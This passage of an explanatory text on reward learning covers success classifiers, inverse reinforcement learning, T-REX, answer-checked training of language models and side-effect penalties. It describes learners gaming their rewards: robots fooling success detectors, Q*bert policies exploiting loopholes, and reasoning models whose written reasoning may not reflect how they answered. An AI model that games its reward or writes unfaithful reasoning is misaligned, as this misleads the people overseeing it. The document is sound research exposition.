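The reward model can also keep learning from new attempts as the policy changes. On real robots, this raised overall success rates by 20 to 26 per cent over the initial policies. In conditions unlike those in training, the gain was 35 to 36 per cent, and 15 to 20 per cent of this came from updating the reward model instead of leaving it fixed. Only the reward model is "demonstration-free", because the initial policies came from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which helped the robots achieve their first successes.

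*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* compares successful attempts with failed ones directly. Let $w^+(s,a)$ be how often a state and action occur at a given step of successful attempts, and $w^-(s,a)$ how often they occur at that step of failed ones. The reward is

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

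where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and the clipping keeps the logarithm within fixed limits. If a push occurs in 6 per cent of successful attempts and 2 per cent of failed ones, the logarithm is 1.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the robot earns a bonus of 0.11 for it. In practice, a discriminator estimates the ratio.

This is close to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but it uses the robot's successes in place of the expert's demonstrations. It avoids VICE's problem with mislabelled successes because it uses only failed attempts as negatives. The paper reports that fine-tuning a large pretrained robot policy took about half as long with this bonus.

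Such a reward also can't guide the robot to its first success. Until the robot has succeeded once, $w^+$ is zero everywhere, so every action gets the same lowest possible bonus. The outcome labels also have to be correct. If a classifier mislabels attempts as successes when they end with the arm in front of the camera, the bonus will reward every step toward that position.

### Vision-language models as success detectors

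With a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, a person can describe success in words instead of providing photographs. The person writes "the mug is on the coaster", and the model's assessment of the robot's camera images serves as the reward. GVL and TOPReward prompt an existing model to estimate progress from video frames, but the eVTA₀ paper describes their rewards as noisy and inconsistent. Other developers train such models further on robot data, mostly expert demonstrations in which progress rises steadily. The resulting models can be unreliable on failed attempts, which make up most of a robot's attempts while it is learning.

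The overall accuracy of a detector is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of real successes and wrongly reports success for 5 per cent of failures:

| Robot's real success rate | Success rate the detector reports | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |

At the start of training, five out of six rewards would be for failures. If these failures have nothing in common, the rewards for them are mostly noise and may do little harm. But if the detector always makes the same mistake, such as accepting the wrong object, the robot learns to fail in that way more often, as the drawer-opening policy did in *CriticHack*.

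The detector should therefore be tested on this particular robot's failures. A person can label 100 failed attempts and count how many the detector accepts. If it accepts none, the true rate at which it accepts failures is probably below 3 per cent. The test needs repeating during training, because a policy that learns to exploit the detector will produce different failures from those in the first sample.

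### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning that the robot is learning to fool the classifier instead of learning the task is a classifier score that keeps rising while the success rate, as judged by a person, does not. Someone has to look at the attempts to notice this, because the training curve looks the same in both cases.

It helps to look at both a random sample of attempts, which gives an estimate of the real success rate, and the highest-scoring failures, which show what the classifier is getting wrong. Twenty random attempts every half hour would be enough to notice a large gap, but even if all twenty are real successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The person should also record how the robot fails, not just how often.

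With VICE, a falling score is not necessarily a bad sign, because the scores also drop when the robot succeeds often.

Background features can also mislead the discriminator. Suppose the person took all the success photographs in the morning with the robot's arm out of the way, and the robot trains in the afternoon with its arm in view. The discriminator can then separate the photographs from the robot's own images perfectly by the shadows or the missing arm, without using the mug. If it uses the shadows, which the robot can't reproduce, even a mug in the middle of the coaster scores low and the robot learns nothing. If it uses the missing arm, the robot may earn a high score just by moving its arm out of the picture.

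Near-perfect accuracy early in training doesn't settle whether this is happening, because real successes and early failures are also easy to tell apart. Three quick tests are more useful:

- Photograph some failures in the same session as the successes, with the mug just off the coaster. They should score low.
- Cover the mug and coaster in the success images. If the scores stay high, the classifier is using something else.
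- Pause training and put the mug on the coaster by hand, in front of the robot's camera. The score should rise.

HIL-SERL's way of collecting images makes this kind of shortcut less likely. A person steers the robot to produce both successes and failures, so the arm appears in both sets of images, and Luo and colleagues crop the images to the area that matters. Someone who prefers to arrange the scene by hand can get much of the same benefit by using the robot's own camera, leaving the arm in view, and alternating between photographs of successes and failures.

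## Whether the learner copies the expert or finds its own solution

Suppose the bowl on the table is off-centre, so the mug can reach the coaster in eight pushes round the left of the bowl (route A) or four round the right (route B). The routes share only the starting position and the coaster. The expert always takes route A. If the person only wants the mug on the coaster, route B is better, but some learners would reject it even after finding it.

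### Two routes to the coaster

Each attempt lasts long enough to record ten states, and the mug stays on the coaster once it gets there.

| Where the mug is | Share of states on route A | Share of states on route B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10% | 10% |
| Left of the bowl | 70% | 0% |
| Right of the bowl | 0% | 30% |
| On the coaster | 20% | 60% |

The two distributions overlap by only 0.3, which is 10 per cent at the start plus 20 per cent on the coaster. A learner that takes route A matches the expert perfectly, so any method that rewards matching the expert's states favours route A. Such a method even discourages the learner from arriving early. If GAIL's discriminator uses only states, a learner on route B earns 0.69 for each state at the start but 0.29 for each one on the coaster, because it spends three times as long there as the expert did.

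Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 on the coaster and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. On a scale where success at every step is worth 1, route A is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$ and route B is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. Recursive classification estimates the same two values from photographs of the finished job, so a learner trained with it also chooses route B.

Whether a method uses matching or maximising does not by itself determine whether the learner copies the expert or finds a new solution. In the VICE paper, Fu and colleagues describe their objective as imitation because they train a model to produce samples that match the success data. If every photograph shows the mug on the coaster, all the data to be matched show it there. Route A overlaps with those data by 0.2 and route B by 0.6.

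| What the learner tries to do | Score of route A | Score of route B |
|---|---|---|
| Match all of the expert's states | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Match the success examples | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maximise the discounted chance of success | 0.430 | 0.656 |

In this example, the choice of data matters more than the choice between matching and maximising. Someone with only demonstrations could keep just the last state of each, so that the learner doesn't have to follow the expert's route.

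The learner still has to find route B, and its objective has to favor that route. With a discount factor of 0.99, route B is worth 0.961 and route A 0.923, so there is much less to gain from the shorter route. VICE's ANY query, which requires only that the mug reach the coaster at some point, favors neither. Short routes are easier to find by accident, though. If the robot pushes at random in one of six directions and only one sequence of pushes works for each route, it will complete route B about once in 1,300 attempts and route A about once in 1.7 million. A learner that starts from the expert's recordings starts with route A and may take a while to try anything else.

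### What an inferred reward makes of the detour

Inverse reinforcement learning can lead to either route, depending on whether the expert could have taken route B.

Assume first that it was open, and that each push costs the expert 1. If the expert cared only about the coaster and the effort, the maximum entropy model would give route A a probability of

$$\frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.018$$

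Thirty recordings that all go left would then be practically impossible, so the learner has to add something to the reward to explain them. A bonus of 1 for each of the seven positions on the left raises the probability of route A to 0.95. Larger bonuses always fit the recordings better, so the designer has to limit the size of the reward. A robot trained on this reward will go left, because the reward includes the expert's apparent preference for the left.

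A penalty on the right would fit the thirty identical recordings equally well. Taking 7 points off route B, spread over its three positions, also gives route A a probability of 0.95, so it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether the expert was drawn to one side or avoiding the other. The bonus and the penalty lead to different behaviour if someone moves the bowl and opens a third route that takes six pushes and avoids all the old positions. The robot then keeps to route A about 95 per cent of the time with the bonus, but takes the new route about 88 per cent of the time with the penalty.

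In the other case, a laptop to the right of the bowl blocked route B while the expert was working. The expert took the only route available, so a reward for the coaster alone fits the recordings perfectly. If the laptop is gone when the robot starts work, the robot will take route B 98 per cent of the time. AIRL's maze test was similar, with a wall in place of the laptop.

This requires the learner's model of the environment to include the laptop, for example because it practised with the laptop in place while learning the reward. If it assumes that the expert chose the route freely, it will again add a bonus for the left. Even with the laptop in its model, the learner can't rule out a bonus, since a reward for being on the left also fits a route that the expert was forced to take, so it has to prefer the simpler reward without the bonus.

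When the expert could have gone either way, a bonus for going left makes sense if the expert had a good reason to choose that side, such as the right side being close to the edge of the table. If the expert went left out of habit, the bonus teaches the robot to prefer the left for no good reason.

### New means and new ends

Learning from success examples lets the learner choose how to reach the goal. Singh and colleagues see this as a major advantage. They argue that showing a robot how to do a task defeats a central purpose of reinforcement learning, which is for the robot to discover how by trial and error.

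Success examples can help a robot find a new way to reach the results they show. They are much less helpful for finding a different result that the person would also accept.

Suppose there is a second coaster of a different colour two pushes from the start, and the person would be equally happy with it but photographed only the first. At a discount factor of 0.9, a mug that reaches the second coaster after two pushes is worth $0.81$ times the probability of success the learner assigns to it. Route B to the first coaster is worth 0.656. The robot will therefore use the second coaster only if the learner puts the chance that it counts as success above 0.81. The photographs don't show whether the second coaster counts, so the learner's estimate depends on whether the network ignores the colour.

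Retraining the classifier, as VICE does, makes the learner less likely to keep reaching an end state that differs from the examples. If the robot starts using the second coaster, a classifier that can distinguish the colours will learn to score that outcome near zero, as it would a false success, because the learner has no data for distinguishing a false success from a new kind of real one. The worst-case version of RCE allows even less departure from the examples, because a state missing from them adds nothing to its score.

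A person can look at the second coaster and confirm that it counts as success, but VICE-RAQ would ask only if the new result already scored highly. The bookshelf robot chose between two slots, but the example photographs had shown books in both.

Examples can also restrict the means by accident. In simulation, Yin and colleagues trained a robot to insert a drawer into a cabinet. The policy flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it in, without ever gripping it firmly. Their hand-written reward did not require a grip. By contrast, most of the success examples in the RCE experiments showed the gripper on or around the object. A classifier trained on similar examples for the cabinet might have scored the pushed-in drawer poorly because the hand was in the wrong place.

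### Learning beyond the demonstrator

Even behavioural cloning can sometimes outperform its expert, although the two-route example suggests that a learner trained on demonstrations can at best equal the expert. If the expert makes occasional random slips, a policy that always takes the expert's most common action will avoid them. It will be steadier than the expert on route A, but it will never take route B.

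In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) call it a critical flaw of inverse reinforcement learning that the learner cannot do much better than the demonstrator. They blame the usual aim of finding a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. If the demonstrator had the right goal but performed badly, such a reward rates the bad performance as nearly optimal.

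Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), also asks for the demonstrations in order from worst to best. It has two steps:

1. Train a network to assign a reward to each state, so that a higher-ranked demonstration has a higher total than a lower-ranked one. The formula is the one used for comparing two answers from a language model, with the totals in place of the rewards of the answers.
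2. Train a policy on the learned reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

This can favour a route that nobody showed. Suppose three ranked recordings, each ten states long, all pass the bowl on the left. The mug spends two states on the coaster in the best recording, one in the next and none in the worst. A reward of 1 for each state on the coaster gives totals of 2, 1 and 0, which explains the ranking. Passing on the left doesn't explain it, because all three recordings do so. Under this reward, route B has a total of 6, well above the best demonstration.

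However, no recording shows a mug to the right of the bowl, so the network has to extrapolate the rewards there. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that fix the reward before training the policy, since the policy may reach states that were not in the demonstrations. With rankings, the learner doesn't have to find a reward that makes the expert's route optimal, but it still gets no information about routes that weren't demonstrated.

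Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, work out when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the best possible expected discounted reward and $J_{\text{demo}}$ the average of the demonstrations. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and let $\epsilon_\Phi$ be the largest difference between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the best policy. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations when

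$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a reward of 1 on the coaster and $\gamma = 0.9$, route B earns 6.56 and route A earns 4.30, so the left-hand side is 2.26. Even if the policy's feature totals are perfect, the condition requires the learned reward to be within 0.11 of the true reward in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted error falls to 0.019. The condition therefore permits very little error when the demonstrator is already close to the best. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may still succeed with larger errors.

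The same paper proves that comparisons can quickly narrow down the possible rewards. If each comparison cuts the remaining set of possible weights at random, seven are enough to remove 99 per cent of the original set. Real comparisons are not random in this sense, and many repeat the same information.

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, so the paper proposes D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) to rank them automatically. D-REX clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with more and more random actions mixed in. It assumes that more noise means worse performance, ranks the attempts accordingly and passes them to T-REX. In the mug example, the clone would reach the coaster less often as the noise increased, so the learner could infer that the coaster matters.

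The two methods used different demonstrations, so the scores below can be used to compare each method with the demonstrator, but not the methods with each other. Each score is the best of three training runs.

| Atari game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
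| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

The results of T-REX and D-REX are good evidence that a learner can surpass poor demonstrations. T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, two of which involved simulated robots. GAIL usually scored below even the average demonstration on the same games.

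However, most of the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, which left plenty of room for improvement. T-REX's rankings in the main tests also came from the true scores. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare pairs of attempts instead, their rankings agreed with the true scores between 63 and 88 per cent of the time. With those rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When the demonstrators were novice human players and the rankings came from the true scores, it beat the best of them in three of five games.

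A learner that is free to find its own solution may find one that people didn't intend, as the enormous Q*bert scores show. T-REX's policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward did not predict scores well in this game, so the result was partly luck. D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both policies succeeded as measured by the game's score, but probably not in the view of someone who wanted the learner to play Q*bert as people normally do. In Pong, T-REX came to favor long, close games.

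So imitation can surpass the expert, but T-REX and D-REX need more than the demonstrations to do it. T-REX needs a ranking of the attempts, and D-REX relies on the assumption that noise makes an attempt worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that this assumption may fail in more complex domains. In the mug example, it could fail if the clone always got stuck against the bowl, because a few random pushes might free it.

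### The same tasks with and without demonstrations

Few experiments vary only whether the learner had a demonstration. Many robot experiments compare cloning with reinforcement learning that also starts from demonstrations. They show that practice helps, but not what the learner would have done without an expert.

Yin and colleagues come closer, because their system had no demonstrations and the three methods they compared it with had 100 each. One method added a cloning objective to reinforcement learning, another gave a bonus for following a demonstration, and the third used the demonstrations only for starting states, taken from points along them. These methods made some progress when the object's starting position barely varied. When the object could start anywhere within a wide area, they often managed the last part of the task but could not complete it from the beginning.

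The demonstrations may not have caused this, because Yin and colleagues' system also had the advantage of varied starting states. It could well have learned even faster with some demonstrations, as they expect.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *ReSkill*, although their learner is a language model that writes and revises robot programs, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each of four simulated tasks, they started one version of the program from a recorded demonstration and two without it. The benchmark's own test determined whether a program succeeded. The figures without a demonstration are for the faster or better of the two versions.

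| Task | Hours to first success, with demonstration | Hours to first success, without | Best test result, with demonstration | Best test result, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Classify objects | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Stack blocks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stack bowls | 2.9 | 0.5 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The first success came sooner with the demonstration on the two tasks with several stages, where it showed the order of the steps, such as putting up the pillars before the long board. It didn't help with simple stacking. The final results differed by one layout in eight on every task, too little to favour either approach. On the tower, the early lead had disappeared by the time the programs succeeded on all eight development layouts, which took 4.5 hours with the demonstration and 4.2 hours without it.

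With so few versions of each program, chance could account for much of the difference in hours, and taking the better of two versions favours the side without a demonstration. The pattern is still plausible, because a demonstration is most useful when the first success is hard to find and less useful once the learner has its own results to improve on. Sun and colleagues stopped developing versions from demonstrations but kept some of what they had learned from them, such as a way of releasing an object while tilting it forward, which they copied into programs developed without the demonstration. Those programs could use the expert's technique without following the rest of the expert's behaviour.

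### Go and language models

The best-known learners that have gone beyond human examples play Go or solve mathematical problems. They learn from an *outcome check*, a programmed test of the final result, rather than from examples of success.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It was given the rules and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict the moves of human experts. The imitator predicted expert moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually favored variations new to human players.

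This is a very clear case of an expert's habits holding back an imitator, but Go is an unusually favourable task. The rules provide a perfect simulator and an exact test of who won. Because the learner plays an opponent of equal strength, it wins about half its games from the start, while a robot might push a mug around for days without a single success. The comparison also doesn't show that human games make a bad starting point, because the imitator did not improve further by playing.

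Language models can learn in a similar way from mathematical problems with known answers. A worked solution is a demonstration, and training on it is behavioural cloning. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own reasoning and a final answer. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. Like the reward for the coaster, this reward depends only on the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the availability of such checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

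DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correct answers and a required format, but did not score the reasoning. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), models trained this way began to check their own work and reconsider earlier steps. They also did better on complex reasoning tasks than models trained only on worked solutions. They seem to have found their own way to solve problems instead of copying an expert's.

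Researchers disagree about whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The dispute centres on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 per cent but a pass@100 of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. If training raises the first problem to 90 per cent and drops the second to zero, the average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while the average pass@100 falls to 50 per cent. The trained model is much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

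*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study, Limit-of-RLVR, that found roughly this pattern in real models. Standard training often improved pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large $k$, and sometimes lowered it. On this view, the model already took route B occasionally, and training made it do so more often.

One reason to expect this is that the model learns from the answers it samples, so a problem on which every sample is wrong gives it no successful reasoning to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and gets 16 samples, the chance of at least one success is about 0.16 per cent. A robot that has never got the mug onto the coaster likewise has no successful attempt to reinforce. Loss of variety may make the problem worse. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites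 work on *entropy collapse*, in which a model converges early, becomes overconfident and stops exploring.

The curriculum paper argues that this limit applies to the standard procedure, and that a model can overcome it if some outside structure first makes the reward informative. It argues that a curriculum, which controls which problems a model trains on and when, can provide that structure. Starting a robot's attempts close to success also makes the reward informative. Worked solutions can also help a model get its first correct answers. *SARL* (2026) describes current reasoning models as typically trained on worked solutions as well as by reinforcement learning, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

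Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. A model that guesses correctly once in a thousand tries has a pass@1000 of 63 per cent, even if it has no method for solving the problem. The Limit-of-RLVR result may therefore understate what training adds. A method that a model uses once in ten thousand tries is also of little use until training makes it common. I think the evidence suggests that training with answer checking reliably strengthens solutions the model can already find by chance, but that reaching others takes some help with exploration.

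A correct answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the written reasoning short at various points to see whether the model's answer changes, and by asking another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding outcomes does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that a reader can verify it. A model that is free to find its own solution may write out reasoning that differs from how it reached its answer.

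Outcome checks differ from success examples most clearly when the learner reaches a result unlike any seen before. The rules of Go determine who won from a final position no one has seen, and a program can check an unfamiliar proof or piece of code in the same way. A classifier trained on photographs has to extrapolate to judge an unfamiliar result. The success of AlphaGo Zero and reasoning models is therefore good evidence for letting the learner find its own method, but weak evidence that a learner with only success examples will recognise a new kind of success. Outcome checks also need an objectively correct answer and an automatic way to verify it, as *SARL* points out, and nobody has written such a check for a tidy room.

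## What examples of success leave unsaid: side effects and forbidden means

If a vase stands to the right of the bowl, in the middle of route B, the mug can still reach the coaster by that route in four pushes, but it knocks the vase over and breaks it. Route A, round the left of the bowl, takes eight pushes and avoids the vase. Most people would go left without thinking about it. The robot's choice depends on what the photographs of success happen to show.

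### What the photographs forbid

Suppose the photographs show the whole table, with the vase upright in every one. A scene with the mug on the coaster and the vase in pieces then matches none of them. Let $g$ be the probability of success that the learner assigns to this scene, and suppose it assigns 1 to the undamaged scene. With a discount factor of 0.9, route A is worth 0.430 and route B is worth $0.656g$, so the robot avoids breaking the vase only if $g$ is below about 0.66. With a discount factor of 0.99, saving four pushes matters less, and the robot avoids breaking the vase if $g$ is below 0.96.

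VICE would probably learn to lower $g$ for broken vases, as it does for false successes, but only after the robot had broken some. For the same reason, it would probably also learn to protect a magazine that happened to lie on the table in every photograph.

Cropping the photographs to the coaster, as HIL-SERL crops its images to the area that matters, removes the vase from the data along with the clutter. The two outcomes then look identical, $g$ is 1, and the robot takes route B. A wider picture would not reveal harm that leaves no trace at the end, such as swinging the arm through the space where someone is sitting.

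Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that there are far more things a robot should not do than things it should. People easily forget to mention what it should not do, such as break a vase, because the world around them already satisfies these preferences.

A demonstration of route A does carry this information. A learner that matches the expert's states will leave the vase alone, even if it has no concept of a vase. However, the recordings would look the same if the expert had never noticed the vase and always went left out of habit. If someone later moves the vase to the left of the bowl, a robot that has learned to keep left will push the mug into it.

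### Photographs of what must not happen

The most direct remedy is to photograph some broken vases, train a second classifier on the photos and penalise the robot whenever the classifier detects a breakage. Because the classifier can check every step, it can also catch temporary harm visible to the camera. But someone has to anticipate each kind of damage, and the table may also have a laptop and a candle on it.

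Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, accept that constraints work well when people know exactly what the agent must avoid, but argue that explicit constraints are too task-specific and need too much human input to be a general solution. A learned constraint can also miss damage. If the classifier fails to recognise a vase that has cracked without falling over, training may favour routes that crack it, for the same reason that it finds false successes.

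### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

A learner could instead work out what is forbidden from what the expert avoided. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is already known and look for rules that explain why the expert did not earn more of it. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of $N$ recordings under a set of constraints $C$ is

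$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \text{ respects } C]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $Z(C)$ sums $e^{R}$ over the trajectories that $C$ still allows. The best single constraint is one that no recording violates and that rules out as much as possible of what the model had expected the expert to do.

If each push has a reward of −1, the model gives route B a probability of 98.2 per cent. Thirty recordings of route A then have a probability of around $10^{-52}$. If the learner forbids the position where the vase stands, route B is no longer possible and the probability of the recordings rises to 1. It is reasonable to infer that this position is forbidden, but forbidding either of the other two positions to the right of the bowl also raises the probability to 1, so the recordings do not show whether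 the expert was protecting the vase or avoiding some patch of table beside it.

One of Scobee and Sastry's experiments suggests a way to tell whether an expert is avoiding the vase or just following a habit. They learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect an obstacle that had appeared there. Similarly, one could record the expert before and after putting the vase on the table. An expert who switched from going right to going left once the vase was there was probably avoiding it.

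The reward has to be known because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. For example, either a bonus for the left side or a ban on the right side could explain why the expert keeps left. The list of constraints also has to be kept short. Forbidding every state the expert never visited would fit the recordings at least as well, but the robot could then only copy the expert. Methods therefore balance the fit against the number of constraints, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes.

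Scobee and Sastry's version also cannot learn a rule that the expert breaks even once, by mistake. If the expert bumps the vase in one of the thirty recordings, the method cannot learn to protect it.

### Penalties for side effects

A penalty for side effects needs no list of forbidden states. Krakovna and colleagues subtract an amount from the reward according to how far the agent has changed the world:

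$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state against which the agent's effect is measured, $d$ measures the deviation from that baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the agent go around a vase but still let it break eggs for an omelette. Breaking either one is irreversible, so the agent has to distinguish the two actions by how much reward each brings.

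Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

In the simplest version, $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't. Suppose every arrangement of the table can occur with the vase intact or broken. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, so $d$ is 0.5, while for a push that the robot can undo, $d$ is 0. Route B is worth 0.226 more than route A, so a $\beta$ above about 0.45 protects the vase, ignoring any discount on the penalty. If $d$ is also 0.5 for breaking the eggs and the omelette is worth 0.656, $\beta$ has to stay below about 1.3 or the robot won't cook.

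The protection weakens when there are several vases. Breaking the first removes half of the states, breaking the second removes half of the rest, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001 to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. This would help, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights.

The choice of baseline matters too. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds. The table shows the results for a discounted version of relative reachability, which also penalises making states slower to reach.

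| Baseline | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The state at the start of the episode | Took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible |
| The state if the agent had done nothing all along | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back to break as it would have done anyway |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe |

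The last baseline clearly did best, but it depends on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the penalty does not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

*Attainable utility preservation* is a related penalty on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents with this penalty avoided side effects in simple environments even when the other goals were chosen at random. This is plausible for the vase, since breaking it would make many random goals easier or harder to achieve.

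Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations. The method has to solve a control problem for every extra goal, offers no principled way to set the weight of the penalty, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version for language-model agents replaces the extra goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ after every action:

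$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one broken vase raises the weight by as much as 19 safe actions lower it, so the breakage rate settles at no more than one in twenty. In Overman and Bayati's tests on software repair and text-based games, the measured rates came close to the chosen targets. But the adjustment works only if someone notices each breakage, and the target still permits some.

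### Reading preferences from the state of the room

A penalty for side effects cannot distinguish changes people want from changes they don't. Shah and colleagues propose looking at the current state of the room, which is evidence of what people care about because they have been living in it.

Their algorithm, *reward learning by simulating the past* (RLSP), treats the state $s_0$ that the robot finds on arrival as the last state of an unseen demonstration by a person, Alice. It looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make this state most probable:

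$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The sum covers everything Alice might have done before the robot came, and the maximum entropy model gives the probability of each possible past. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one it was given for its task.

Suppose Alice has already pushed one mug across the table, and the vase is still standing. If she doesn't care about vases, the model puts the chance that she took route A at only 1.8 per cent. If she cares a great deal, the chance is close to 100 per cent. The intact vase is therefore about 56 times as probable if she cares. A robot that initially considered it equally likely that she cares or doesn't would now be 98 per cent sure that she does.

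This works only if Alice had a chance to break the vase. If it stands in a corner she never goes near, it will stay unbroken whether or not she cares about it, so the robot can't infer her preference from the intact vase.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds, and the robot behaved as intended in four. It walked round a vase on the way to a door and kept clear of a moving toy train. It inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more, and from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train to keep running. In the fifth world, Alice's shortest path did not go near the vase, and the robot broke it.

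The robot also learned a slight preference for carpets, because most of Alice's likely routes crossed them. This is the same mistake as treating the expert's habit of going left as a rule. Both errors went away when the robot was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered many more possible pasts, including some that would have taken her through the vase and many that avoided the carpets.

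Krakovna and colleagues expect RLSP to interfere with natural changes, because it takes the starting state as its reference. The toy train is some evidence against this, though a single grid world does not settle the question. An agent with a simple penalty on deviations broke the train to keep it in one place, while RLSP assigned no importance to the train's location.

RLSP also assumes that the state of a room reflects what people want. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot should not conclude that he likes the mess. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that people who fail to achieve something within their reach did not necessarily want to fail.

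### Simulating the past with neural networks

The original RLSP needs known dynamics, hand-written features and few enough states to consider every possible past. Lindner and colleagues replace these with learned models, although they still use a simulator. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

1. Start from the observed state and simulate backwards, using one network that guesses the previous action and another that guesses the previous state. Add up the features along the way.
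2. Start from the earlier state this reaches and simulate forwards with the policy that is best under the current reward. Add up the features again.
3. Raise the reward for features that were more common in the backward simulation, and lower it for those that were more common in the forward one.

If the current reward favours breaking the vase, the forward simulation ends with a broken vase, but the vase is intact in the backward simulation because it is intact in the observed state. The third step then lowers the reward for breaking the vase.

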